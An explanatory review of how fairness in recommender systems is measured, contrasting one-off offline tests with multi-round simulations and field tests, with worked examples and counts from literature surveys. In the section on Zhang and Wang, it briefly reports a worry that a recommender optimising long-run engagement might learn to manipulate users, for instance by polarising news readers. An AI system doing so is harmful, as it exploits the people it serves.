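# Static and dynamic evaluation of fairness in recommender systems

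## How does a recommender system work, and what would make it unfair?

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for each user from a catalogue too large to search by hand. The items may be songs, films, news articles, products, job openings or other people. Research on the fairness of these systems examines whether some users, or some of the people behind the items, get worse results than they should. Most researchers measure fairness once, on a fixed dataset. But a recommender keeps learning from how people respond to its lists, so its fairness can change after the measurement. A smaller body of work therefore measures fairness repeatedly.

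### From past choices to a ranked list

A recommender system starts with a record of which users chose which items. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) distinguishes explicit feedback, such as a star rating, from implicit feedback, such as a click or a purchase, which only suggests that the user liked the item. The system uses this record to score every item for each user, ranks the items by score, and shows the user the top of the list, typically between one and twenty items. Before showing the list, it usually removes items the user already knows.

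A common way to compute the scores is collaborative filtering, which assumes that people with similar histories will like similar things. In one version, matrix factorisation, the system gives every user and every item a short row of numbers, multiplies the two rows entry by entry and adds up the products. A user with the numbers (0.9, 0.1) and a song with the numbers (0.8, 0.3) get a score of 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. Training adjusts these numbers until the scores fit the record. *Fairness-aware Personalized Ranking Recommendation via Adversarial Learning* (Zhu, Wang and Caverlee, 2021) describes an influential training method called Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which takes an item the user chose and one the user did not, and shifts the numbers so that the chosen item scores higher. An item the user has never seen counts as not chosen.

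New users arrive, the catalogue grows and tastes shift, so the operator has to retrain the system on new responses. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) presents this cycle as an algorithm for its simulation. The system trains on all the data so far and produces a list for every user. Each user picks an item from the list and rates it, and the system adds the new ratings to the data and trains again. One pass through these steps is a round. Many simulations skip the retraining, which *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) criticises as a departure from how real platforms work. Retraining creates a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape the behaviour that the next version of the model learns from.

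### Who can lose out

Users lose out when they get worse recommendations than other people. A job site might keep sending one group of applicants irrelevant or badly paid openings. Users can also get worse recommendations just because their taste is unusual. Abdollahpouri and Burke found in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2019) that many algorithms gave film viewers with niche interests lists made up mostly of popular films.

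A recommender can also be unfair to providers, the people or firms behind the items, such as artists and sellers. Providers need exposure, the attention that comes with a place in the list. An artist earns no royalties from a song that listeners never come across. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) notes that bias can cost ride-hailing drivers part of their income. On a social network that suggests new contacts, every member is both a user and a provider, since each receives suggestions and is suggested to others.

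Group fairness requires that groups of users or items, such as women and men, or songs from small and large labels, fare comparably on average. Individual fairness requires that similar individuals get similar treatment, whatever group they belong to. The two can conflict, since favouring a group to raise its average may mean passing over a better-qualified individual outside it. Most published work compares groups. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, suspect this is because group fairness is easier to measure, since individual fairness needs a definition of "similar" and there is no agreed one.

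### Measuring exposure

People look at the top of a list more than at the bottom. The usual convention sets the worth of position *r* at

$$v(r) = \frac{1}{\log(r+1)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, first place is worth 1, second place 0.63 and fifth place 0.39. Another base would rescale all the values and leave their ratios alone. An operator may also vary the order from one visit to the next, so the exposure of an item *d* is an average over the positions where it might appear:

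$$E(d) = \sum_{r} P(d,r)\, v(r)$$

Here *P(d, r)* is the probability that the system shows item *d* in position *r*. Parity of exposure then requires equal average exposure per member for two groups *A* and *B*:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{d \in A} E(d) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{d \in B} E(d)$$

These definitions follow *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018). *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) applies them to suggested contacts.

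Suppose a music service shows a listener five songs, three from major labels and two from independent artists, always in this order:

| Position | Worth | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Major label |
| 2 | 0.63 | Major label |
| 3 | 0.50 | Independent |
| 4 | 0.43 | Major label |
| 5 | 0.39 | Independent |

The major-label songs have a total exposure of 2.06, or 0.69 each. The independent songs have 0.89, or 0.44 each, which is roughly a third less. Independent songs make up 40 percent of the list and get 30 percent of its exposure.

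Moving the independent songs to positions 2 and 3 nearly closes the gap, at 0.57 against 0.61. No fixed order of these five songs does better, but a mixture of orders can. If the service uses that order on four visits out of five and puts the independent songs first and last on the fifth, both groups average 0.59. Singh and Joachims give a general way to compute such mixtures, by finding the probabilities *P(d, r)* that serve the user best while keeping exposure equal.

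### Measuring accuracy and concentration

For users, the simplest fairness measure is a difference in accuracy between groups. A standard accuracy score is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which uses the same position weights. Add up the worth of the positions that hold items the user likes, then divide by the highest total that any ordering could have reached:

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_r \text{rel}(r)\, v(r)}{\text{best possible value of the same sum}}$$

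In the simplest case rel(*r*) is 1 if the user likes the item in position *r* and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means that everything the user likes stands at the top. Take the table again. A listener who likes only the songs in positions 1 and 2 gets an NDCG of 1. A listener who likes only the two independent songs gets 0.89 / 1.63 = 0.54. The gap between two groups of users is the absolute difference between their average scores:

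$$\text{gap} = \left|\,\overline{\text{NDCG}}_{A} - \overline{\text{NDCG}}_{B}\,\right|$$

If every listener in group *A* were like the first of these two and every listener in group *B* like the second, the gap would be 0.46.

The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unevenly a quantity is spread over items. Sort the *n* items from the smallest amount to the largest, call the amounts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and compute

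$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\, x_i}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i}$$

The index is 0 when all items have the same amount, and it approaches 1 when one item out of many has everything. For the five exposures in the table it is 0.19. It would still be 0.19 if the independent songs took the top two places, because the five values would only change order. The index measures concentration, not who benefits from it. *Evolution of Popularity Bias* (2022) applies the formula to the clicks each item has received relative to the size of its true audience, but sorts the items by audience size, so its version is negative when items with small audiences do better than items with large ones.

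One more measure starts from what users want. Zhu and colleagues call it ranking-based equal opportunity. For each group of items, take all the cases in which a user likes an item from that group, and compute the share of those cases in which the item made it into the user's list. This share is the group's recall. When the two groups are popular and unpopular items, the measure goes by the name PopREO. It is the standard deviation of the two recalls divided by their mean, as in the code that Anelli and Pomo wrote for Elliot, a software library for testing recommenders. With recall *a* for popular items and *b* for unpopular ones, it simplifies to

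$$\text{PopREO} = \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

If the system recommends 30 percent of the popular items that users would like and 10 percent of the unpopular ones, PopREO is the difference between these recalls divided by their sum, or 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Zero means equal recall, and 1 means that recall is zero for one group. Recalls of 3 percent and 1 percent also give 0.5, so PopREO is hard to interpret without an accuracy score.

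Zhu and colleagues measured such differences on MovieLens, a widely used set of film ratings, with genres as the groups. Bayesian Personalized Ranking placed 9.5 percent of the science-fiction films that users liked in their top five recommendations, but only 5.4 percent of the horror films they liked. Science fiction also had about two and a half times as many ratings per film as horror.

### When is a skewed distribution unfair?

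All of these measures detect differences, which may or may not be wrong. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) uses "bias" to mean a systematic deviation of a system's data or outputs from some target, and "fairness" to mean a moral, legal or ethical judgement about how the system treats people. Some biases are unfair, some are harmless, and a designer may deliberately add one to correct another.

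Bias and unfairness are most often confused in the case of popularity bias, where a recommender favours already popular items more than their popularity or quality warrants. Deldjoo and colleagues object that in many papers, researchers try to raise the share of unpopular items without explaining why a low share is wrong. Some items are unpopular because they are poor, and a system can score well by recommending them if the measure simply counts unpopular items in its lists. Deldjoo and colleagues make a similar point about very active users, who tend to get more accurate lists because the system has more data on them. It is not obvious that this wrongs anyone, and making these users' lists worse to close the gap might itself be unfair.

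Neither parity of exposure nor the Gini index depends on whether anybody wants the items, which is a serious problem. In an example from Singh and Joachims, six people apply for a software job, three men and three women. The men's relevance to employers is 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the women's is 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men on top, which gives them an average exposure of 0.71 against 0.39 for the women. (Singh and Joachims speak of 30 percent less exposure, which is about the difference between the two averages; relative to the men's figure, the women get 45 percent less.) A difference of 0.03 in relevance thus produces a very large difference in opportunity, and the 0.03 might itself come from a few prejudiced employers. Parity looks like a sensible remedy here. In a nearly identical version of the example, it reduced the list's usefulness to employers by only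 about 0.4 percent. But if the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, parity would require exactly the same ranking, and about every second name on the list would be of little use.

PopREO is less open to the objection because it leaves out items that no user likes. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two groups of items, in which eight user-item pairs in the first group and four in the second are matches, meaning the user likes the item. Equal recommendation rates would ignore that difference and put the first group at a disadvantage. Equal opportunity recommends half of each group's matches, four from the first and two from the second. They favor equal rates where the system ranks people, as in hiring, and equal opportunity where it ranks things like films and songs.

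That is a reasonable default, but in practice "liked" means that the stored data shows the user choosing the item, and people can only choose items they have come across. If few people saw an item, it will look as though few people wanted it.

So a fairness claim needs an argument from outside the formula. For example, listeners with niche tastes might also belong to groups that society already marginalises, and Deldjoo and colleagues accept that serving them better could then be a matter of fairness. They ask researchers to state such assumptions openly.

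### Three ways of testing

Researchers test recommenders in three ways, and by far the most common is the offline experiment on stored data. The researcher hides part of the data, trains the system on the rest, checks how many of the hidden choices appear in the recommendation lists, and computes fairness measures from the same lists. Offline experiments are inexpensive and let researchers compare many algorithms on several datasets. But stored data are incomplete, and the test usually treats an item the user never rated as one the user does not want. If the researcher picks the hidden part at random rather than by date, the system may also learn from choices made later than the ones it has to predict.

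In a user study, a small number of participants try out a prototype under controlled conditions, and the researcher can ask them what they think of it. Their opinions do not always agree with the computed measures. Deldjoo and colleagues describe a study of job recommendations in which a correction made the lists fairer by the chosen measure without reducing accuracy, but the participants preferred the uncorrected lists.

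A field test runs on the real users of a live system, usually as an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. LinkedIn tested a re-ranking method for gender balance by switching it on for a randomly chosen half of the recruiters using its search tool. Field tests come closest to the conditions that matter, but they are slow and expensive, and Akpinar and colleagues point out that a bad version can harm the people who receive it. On a social network, members of different test groups also connect with one another, so a change made for one group can affect the other.

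## What is the difference between static and dynamic evaluation?

A static evaluation produces one fairness value for one model. The usual offline experiment is of this kind. If *f*₀ is the model, *D*₀ the fixed dataset with its training part and its hidden test part, and *M* a fairness measure, such as PopREO or the accuracy gap between two groups of users, then

$$f_0 = \text{Train}(D_0^{\text{train}}), \qquad M = \text{Measure}(f_0, D_0^{\text{test}})$$

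No user ever sees the lists, so the recommendations cannot change the data.

A dynamic evaluation follows a sequence of models. In round *t*, the researcher trains model *f*ₜ on the data *D*ₜ and produces a set of lists *L*ₜ. People respond to the lists, and their responses *R*ₜ join the data for the next round:

$$f_t = \text{Train}(D_t), \qquad L_t = \text{Recommend}(f_t), \qquad D_{t+1} = D_t \cup R_t$$

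The researcher computes *M* in every round, giving a series *M*₀, *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on. *M*₀ is roughly the value a static test would have given. The case for dynamic evaluation is that *M*₀ may be a poor guide to the later values.

In a live system *R*ₜ depends on *L*ₜ, which closes the feedback loop. People's tastes may shift as well. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the loop in terms of control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. They give each user an internal state *x*ₜ, which can stand for tastes or opinions, and let the lists affect both the response and the next state. In simplified notation:

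$$R_t = g(x_t, L_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = h(x_t, L_t)$$

Providers have a state too, since a musician may turn to styles that attract more listeners. A simulation with fixed tastes still counts as a dynamic evaluation, although *x* stays the same and only the data and the model change.

### Four designs that look alike

Researchers do not label their tests consistently. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 517 papers and found the same label on different procedures, and different labels on closely related ones. Four designs are especially easy to confuse. Suppose a music service has a log of everything its listeners played from January to December:

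| Design | Training data | Test data | Values of *M* | Responses depend on the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | A random 80 percent of the year's plays | The other 20 percent | 1 | No |
| Single split by date | January to October | November and December | 1 | No |
| Replay | January to June, then January to July, and so on | The following month each time | 6 | No |
| Closed-loop simulation | January to June, then also the simulated plays | Each simulated round | One per round | Yes |

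A random split lets the model train on data from after the events it has to predict. When it predicts a play from May, its training data shows which songs became hits in the autumn, so an artist hardly anyone knew in May can already look popular. Mancino and colleagues accept random splits when the task is to fill in missing entries in a fixed table of users and items. Such a test can show that a model serves one group worse than another across the year's data, but not whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

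A common variant called leave-one-out hides each user's last choice and trains on the earlier ones. Because users make their last choices on different dates, the model can train on data from after the choice it has to predict. If Anna left the service in March and Ben stayed until December, the model can learn from Ben's summer choices before it predicts Anna's last song. *SplitLight* (2026), which presents a tool for checking datasets and splits, reports that this leak affected 89 percent of the test items in Diginetica, an online shopping dataset.

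Splitting the data at a single date avoids this problem by keeping later events out of the training data. *Time to Split* (2025) considers this necessary for any realistic test. The cutoff must also apply to data preparation. Mancino and colleagues point out that popularity counts and activity filters leak information too if researchers compute them on the full log. This matters a lot in fairness research, where popularity counts often define the groups. Many researchers also remove users and items from the test data if they don't appear in the training data. This excludes newcomers such as new artists, who may well need exposure most.

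Even a careful split by date is static, because it tests one model and gives one value of *M*. *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (2022) notes that such a split evaluates the model at a single point in time. It can show how well a model trained on data through October would have performed in November and December, but a real service would probably have retrained the model by then.

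In replay, the researcher moves the cutoff forward step by step and retrains the model each time. *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* calls this the timeline scheme and treats the usual offline test as a special case with one window that covers the whole timeline. Shorter windows let less of the future leak into the training data but require retraining more often. *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) describes the extreme version, in which the researcher gets recommendations from the model before each event, compares them with what the user did, and then trains the model on that event.

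Replay can reveal real change, such as a gap that widens as new artists arrive or tastes shift. It cannot show how listeners would have answered a different recommender, because the responses come from the log whichever model is under test:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t \cup R_t^{\text{log}}$$

Two models get the same data for August even if they recommend entirely different songs in July. A recommended song also counts as a miss if the listener never played it, as in other offline tests.

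This is a serious limitation when evaluating a fairness correction. Suppose the correction moves independent artists up the lists in July. The August model then trains on July data from users who never saw the corrected lists. Every month the correction starts again from uncorrected data, so replay cannot show whether its effects build up or wear off.

In a closed-loop simulation, simulated listeners choose from the lists under test according to a choice model, and their choices become training data. *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, for example, simulates two years with monthly retraining, and an adoption rate sets how often a user picks from the 20 recommended items instead of choosing independently. Two recommenders that start from the same data can diverge over time, and the researcher can run the same two years with and without a correction. But if the choice model is wrong, the results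 do not describe how real listeners behave.

In a field test, the responses come from real users and also depend on the lists they are shown. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, count both live A/B tests and multi-round simulations as dynamic evidence. For A/B tests, that seems right only if the test lasts through several rounds of retraining and reports *M* more than once, since a single average per version gives little information about how *M* changes.

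### Moving groups and averages over time

Here, as in the work of Deldjoo and colleagues, an assessment is static if it takes place at a single point in time. Some researchers instead apply "static" and "dynamic" to definitions of fairness. *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022) calls a definition static if it assumes that users' preferences and items' properties never change. *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) applies the distinction to group membership. It divides items into popular and unpopular groups, and an item changes groups when its popularity changes.

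The choice between fixed and moving groups can decide the result. Suppose five songs share 100 units of exposure:

| Song | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 |
| B | 35 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 35 |
| D | 10 | 10 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

In round 1, songs A and B are popular, and the popular and unpopular groups differ by 29 units in average exposure. By round 10, C has become a hit and B has faded. If the groups keep their original members, the difference has shrunk to 8. If membership follows popularity, C replaces B in the popular group and the difference is still 29. The first calculation shows whether the songs that began as unpopular have caught up, and the second shows whether being unpopular still reduces a song's exposure as much as before. Both calculations are reasonable and use the same dynamic evaluation. The choice between them rarely arises with groups such as women and men.

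A requirement can also apply to a whole period instead of each round. De Pasquale and colleagues distinguish instantaneous fairness, which must hold at every step, from fairness over time, which must hold over a longer window. Neither guarantees the other. Two artists who take turns at the top of the list have unequal exposure every day but equal exposure over the month. *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation* (2023) gives an example of the reverse, with five rounds of four-item lists. Each of two groups gets half the places in every round, but exposure is still uneven over the five rounds. This can happen if the same two songs always fill their group's places.

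Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, describe a family of definitions that add up each group's results over all rounds and compare the totals. One of them, return parity, multiplies the result *r* in round *t* by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1, so that later rounds count for less. The expected totals of groups *A* and *B* may then differ by at most a tolerance ε:

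$$\left|\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_A(t) - \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_B(t)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Totals and averages don't show the direction of change. *CVTT* (2022) notes that an algorithm whose accuracy keeps improving can have the same mean accuracy as one that keeps getting worse. Likewise, a fairness gap that grows from 0.05 to 0.25 over five evenly spaced measurements averages 0.15, as does one that shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05. Discounting later gaps can even make the worsening system look fairer. With γ = 0.9, the growing gap adds up to 0.57 and the shrinking gap to 0.66.

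Beel (2017), in *It's Time to Consider 'Time' when Evaluating Recommender-System Algorithms*, proposed that researchers compute their measures for each week or month and plot the results over time. An average can accompany the plot but should not replace it.

### The lending studies

Much of the early evidence against static fairness tests came from lending. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what a fairness rule does to the people it should protect once the bank has made its decisions. In their model, the bank lends to a share τ(*x*) of the people with credit score *x*. Borrowers who repay gain points, and borrowers who default lose points. If π(*x*) is the share of a group with score *x*, and Δ(*x*) is the expected change in score for a borrower, the group's average score changes by

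$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

People who get no loan keep their score. Suppose repaying adds 50 points and defaulting costs 100, and a disadvantaged group of 100 people looks like this:

| People | Chance of repaying | Expected change in score with a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +35 |
| 20 | 75% | +12.5 |
| 60 | 50% | −25 |

If the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it makes money only on the top 20. Lending to them raises the group's average score by 7 points. Lending to the next 20 as well would raise it by 9.5, although the bank would lose money on the second 20.

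Suppose a fairness rule called demographic parity requires equal lending rates in both groups. If the other group is much larger and the bank wants to lend to 80 percent of it, the cheapest way to comply is to lend to 80 percent of the small group too. Forty people with an even chance of default now get loans, and the small group's average score falls by half a point. A static test of the lending rates would show perfect parity despite this fall.

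Liu and colleagues define active harm as a fall in the group's average score, and relative harm as the group doing worse than it would have without the rule. In the example, relative harm begins when the bank lends to more than 50 percent of the group, and active harm begins above 78 percent. Extra lending up to 50 percent leaves the group no worse off than an unconstrained bank would, and usually better off.

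Equal opportunity, which requires equal lending rates among people who would repay, can also help or harm the disadvantaged group. It sometimes avoids the damage that demographic parity does, but sometimes makes the bank lend less to the group than it would without any rule. Liu and colleagues found no rule that was best in every case, and their experiments on American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory. They also found that fairness rules do harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay.

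Liu and colleagues showed that a rule can pass a static test and still harm the group. The harm depends on the assumptions about Δ(*x*), which a bank would have to know or estimate. The model covers only one step because, over longer periods, the wider economy might matter more than the bank's decisions.

D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues used simulation to evaluate fairness over time in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). Srinivasan's *ML-fairness-gym* (2020), a presentation of the paper's simulation software, reports a 100-step lending simulation. Under an equal opportunity rule, the bank lent too readily to the disadvantaged group, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than it did when the bank only maximised profit. But the disadvantaged group also received many more loans. Whether the rule helped them depends on whether credit scores or access to loans is the better measure of welfare,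 which the simulation cannot settle.

The simulation also showed that equal rates for two groups at every step can still produce unequal rates overall. Suppose a bank approves 50 percent of creditworthy applicants from both groups in the first year and 80 percent in the second. Group A has 20 such applicants in the first year and 80 in the second, while group B has 80 and then 20. Over the two years, the bank approves 74 percent of group A and 56 percent of group B. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It can also occur in recommenders, because the mix of users and items changes from round to round.

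In these models, the bank's decisions change people's credit scores but not who applies. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) let lending decisions affect who applies in a simulation with 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Approvals encourage a group to apply again, and wealthier groups apply more. One lender was penalized for unequal approval rates among creditworthy applicants. It met the criterion early, which left the penalty with little effect, and it then behaved much like a lender that maximized only profit. The wealth gap between men and women ended at about 1,087 units, close to the 1,181 under the profit-only lender. When the penalty applied to the wealth gap instead, the gap ended at 46.5, and the lender made about two thirds of the maximum profit.

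Under the versions of equal opportunity tested, between 15 and 26 percent of each group never got a loan. With the penalty for unequal rates, the share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at 5 to 7 percent and then fell to 1.8 percent. Approval rates stayed equal, but fewer and fewer women applied. A fairness measure that covers only current participants can miss people who have given up, as could happen when artists or users leave a platform.

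Palit and colleagues read this as confirming Liu's result, but the cause is different. In their simulation, the gap grows because wealthier people apply more often. Excessive lending cannot cause the harm it does in Liu's model, because a default does not make the borrower poorer. The figures also depend on the learning algorithm. They come from a lender that takes the population's reactions into account, whereas a standard algorithm ended up approving nearly everyone in five of the six settings.

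### From loans to recommendations

Zhang and Wang (2021) applied this argument to recommenders in a short position paper, *Recommendation Fairness*. They noted that more and more recommenders use reinforcement learning, a method that chooses actions for their long-run reward, so a recommendation can be rewarded for its effect on what the user does later. They argued that fairness research should make the same shift and replace static evaluation and one-off corrections with "dynamic monitoring and non-stop control".

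They gave two main reasons. Existing corrections treated the protected groups as fixed, though popular items can become unpopular and unpopular items can become popular. Imposing a static criterion at every step may also make unfairness worse, a claim for which they cite the 2018 and 2020 lending studies, among other works. They also worried that a system with long-run goals might learn to manipulate its users, for example by polarising news readers early on because polarised readers are easier to keep engaged. This would also be a fairness problem if some groups were more susceptible than others.

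A recommender learns little about items it rarely shows, much as a bank learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. But recommendation has no direct equivalent of a default, which causes the harm in Liu's model. The lending studies therefore give a reason to test recommenders over many rounds, but they don't show how often a static test would mislead. The tools to measure this were also missing in 2021. ML-fairness-gym covered loans, college admissions and the allocation of attention, and Zhang and Wang knew of no simulator made for fairness in recommendation.

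## What share of published studies is static?

Probably at least four in five published studies are static, although none of the available reviews counts them directly. Most of the reviews record whether an experiment involved people, but an experiment without people isn't necessarily static, since a simulation can run for many rounds. The reviews also cover different topics and periods.

### The count for fairness research

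The most direct count comes from a review that Deldjoo and colleagues published in April 2023. They searched a computer science bibliography for titles with terms such as "fair recommend" and "debias recommend", followed up references, and kept 157 papers that explicitly mention fairness. The oldest dates from 2017. Only 16 of the 157, about 10 percent, considered a changing environment.

That percentage may understate the dynamic share, because the 157 papers include conceptual work that doesn't test anything, such as guidelines for designers. Deldjoo and colleagues compared the research methods of 83 technical papers. If all 16 dynamic papers were among those 83, the dynamic share would be 19 percent. The share is unlikely to be higher, because the 83 exclude analytic papers, which also measure what recommenders do.

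The number of papers that tracked a fairness measure over many rounds is probably below 16. Deldjoo and colleagues call work dynamic if it accounts for new interactions, new items or changing user groups, and work can do this without retraining a model over several rounds. One of their examples is a framework that chooses between re-ranking methods to serve several fairness goals. A researcher could test this framework without feeding people's responses back into the model.

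Experiments with people were rarer still. Among the 83 technical papers, 6 involved people and 3 reported field tests.

### Checking the figure of 115 out of 127

Stoecker and colleagues write that 115 of 127 studies (91 percent) used offline tests without considering model updates. They take the figure from *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024), which covers papers published up to January 2024. Klimashevskaia and colleagues report reviewing 123 papers. The total may be 127 because some papers used more than one kind of test.

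The survey supports a figure of about this size for offline testing. It lists six papers with user studies and three with A/B tests, which would leave 114 of the 123 papers, or 93 percent, without human participants. But it does not support the qualification about model updates, because Klimashevskaia and colleagues sort evaluations into offline experiments, user studies and field tests. A closed-loop simulation counts as offline even if it retrains the model in every round.

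The survey describes at least six reviewed papers that follow bias over time. They include simulations that return users' feedback to the training data, a correction applied repeatedly, and an audit in which bots clicked through YouTube's recommendations. If the 115 include all six, 109 static studies remain, which is 86 percent of 127. The true share could be lower, because the survey did not set out to list every study that follows bias over time, or higher, because an A/B test can also be static.

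So the figure somewhat overstates the static share, though probably not by much. A bigger problem is that it covers research on popularity bias, and only 56 of the 123 papers address fairness. Stoecker and colleagues assume that research on other kinds of bias is roughly similar, and conclude that their requirement of live or simulated testing rules out around 90 percent of studies. Their 90 percent is the same figure applied to a wider field, so it should not count as a second estimate.

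Klimashevskaia and colleagues also found that a number of papers describe popularity bias as reinforcing itself over time, but that many of these papers never investigate the reinforcement.

### Newer and broader counts

A more recent review, *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025), reports a similar number. It is based on a May 2025 literature search for work on calibration, which adjusts a list to match the mix of a user's past choices. For example, someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films would get about 70 percent romances. Some researchers use calibration as a fairness correction, for example so that people with niche tastes do not get lists full of hits. Of the 53 papers reviewed, 88 percent used offline tests, 8 percent used user studies, one reported a field test, and one had no experiments.

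Like the popularity-bias survey, this count does not separate static tests from simulations over many rounds. However, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach report that most of the papers split existing data into training and test parts, at random or by date, which is the usual static design. They also found no description of the split in 27 percent of the papers they checked for one. The choice of split affects what a static test can show, so readers of those papers cannot tell how much the results mean.

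Researchers who specialise in evaluation also work mostly offline. *Exploring the Landscape of Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Bauer, Zangerle and Said, 2024) reviews 57 papers from 2017 to 2022 that were about evaluation itself, such as proposals for new measures or criticisms of existing ones. It excludes papers that merely test a new recommender. Offline experiments were the most common, and researchers mostly ran online tests in combination with another method. Few papers measured anything beyond accuracy. The review provides little direct evidence about fairness research, but researchers who wanted to evaluate fairness dynamically would have had few examples to follow.

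In 2026, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach still called most academic evaluation "myopic" because it assesses accuracy and fairness only at isolated points in time. Their judgement is informed by running multi-round simulations themselves, but it is not based on a count of studies. It suggests that the share of static studies had not changed much.

### Why 24 out of 347 is not a share

Stoecker and colleagues searched for studies that had tested a bias correction over several rounds or on a live system. They screened 347 records and kept 24. Neither number is suitable for calculating the share of fairness research that is dynamic, so their ratio, 7 percent, is not an estimate of that share.

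Stoecker and colleagues found the 347 records by searching for bias in combination with terms such as "feedback loop", "bias amplification", "echo chamber" or "recommender system", plus words like "mitigation". They did not include "fairness" as a search term. The ACM Digital Library, a large computing database, supplied 318 of the records. Many of these were unrelated to feedback loops, which was the most common reason for excluding a record at the first stage. The reviewers then read the remaining 216 papers in full. At this stage, they most often excluded papers because they lacked a live or simulated test, but they do not report how many they excluded for that reason alone.

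The 24 studies are also a poor measure of how much dynamic fairness research exists. A study had to apply a correction to qualify, so a simulation that only measured how unfairness develops would not count. Stoecker and colleagues mention FADE and FairAgent in their introduction as examples of the dynamic approach, but neither framework is among the 24. Two of the 24 studies are not about recommenders.

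Many of the others did not measure fairness. Of the 24 studies, 13 (54 percent) measured only performance, such as accuracy or the share of recommendations that users click. Four (17 percent) measured only fairness, and seven (29 percent) measured both. The abstract of the review gives six for the last group, which is the right number if one leaves out the studies that are not about recommenders. The 22 recommender studies break down as follows:

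| Tested with | Performance only | Fairness only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| A/B test | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Simulation and A/B test | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 4 | 6 | 22 |

Only ten recommender studies in this sample tested a correction dynamically and measured its effect on fairness, and seven of those used only simulation. Ten may be too high a count, because the most common fairness measure was the Gini index, which does not compare groups. The classification also involves some judgement. Stoecker and colleagues put one A/B test of calibration under "performance only", although Corrêa da Silva and Jannach report that the test also examined whether calibration helped less popular films.

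The sample collected by Stoecker and colleagues does not show the recent shift towards dynamic testing that they see. Fourteen of the 24 studies appeared from 2020 to 2022, and eight from 2023 to mid-2025. The sample is small and the search terms were narrow, so this is weak evidence of a decline, but there is no sign of rapid growth either.

### Why static tests dominate

One reason is that researchers study the data they can download. More than a third of the papers that Deldjoo and colleagues reviewed used one of the MovieLens datasets. Some of these datasets contain no sensitive attributes such as gender, so researchers often divide films into popular and unpopular groups instead. Deldjoo and colleagues would like more work on areas where discrimination does real damage, such as job recommendation, but suitable public data are scarce. MovieLens is also tidier than most real data. Klimashevskaia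 and colleagues point out that it includes only users and films with at least a certain number of ratings, whereas a real shop has many customers with one or two purchases and many products that nobody has bought.

The choice of dataset explains why so much research is offline, but it does not fully explain why the research is static, because a simulation can also start from MovieLens. Simulations take more work and more assumptions. Comparing five algorithms on three datasets takes 15 training runs in a static test. Following them over 20 rounds with retraining takes 300, and the researcher must repeat all 300 to test whether the result depends on the choice model. The researcher also has to persuade reviewers that the simulated users behave at all like real ones, which a static test does not require.

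Static tests also make comparison easier. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe offline evaluation as quick, reproducible and controlled. Researchers can test a new fairness correction on the same data as earlier ones and compare the scores. Stoecker and colleagues found no widely used shared framework for simulations, so two research teams may get different results because their simulated users follow different rules.

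This advantage is smaller than it looks. Klimashevskaia and colleagues note that some researchers count the top 20 percent of items as popular, while others count the top 10 percent or even the top 1 percent, and that this choice changes the results. Researchers also filter the same dataset in different ways and don't always report it. Shared datasets don't guarantee fair comparisons of accuracy either. Bauer and colleagues cite an earlier check of 12 recommenders based on neural networks, in which properly tuned simpler methods beat 11 of them.

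The way researchers frame the problem also favors static evaluation. According to Deldjoo and colleagues, computer scientists usually take a definition of fairness as given and look for an algorithm that scores well on it. Most of the technical papers in their review propose such an algorithm. A static test is enough for these papers because it can show that the fairness score went up and that accuracy hardly fell. Researchers can publish without checking whether the improvement survives the next retraining.

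The most convincing dynamic evidence would come from real users over a long period, but few researchers can get it. A/B tests are costly, and Klimashevskaia and colleagues say that researchers quite rarely get the chance to run one. Of the 24 studies sampled by Stoecker and colleagues, 17 had at least one author from industry, which fits this explanation. User studies don't require access to a platform, but most of those in the popularity-bias survey had only a few dozen participants, and a single session cannot show what happens after several rounds of retraining.

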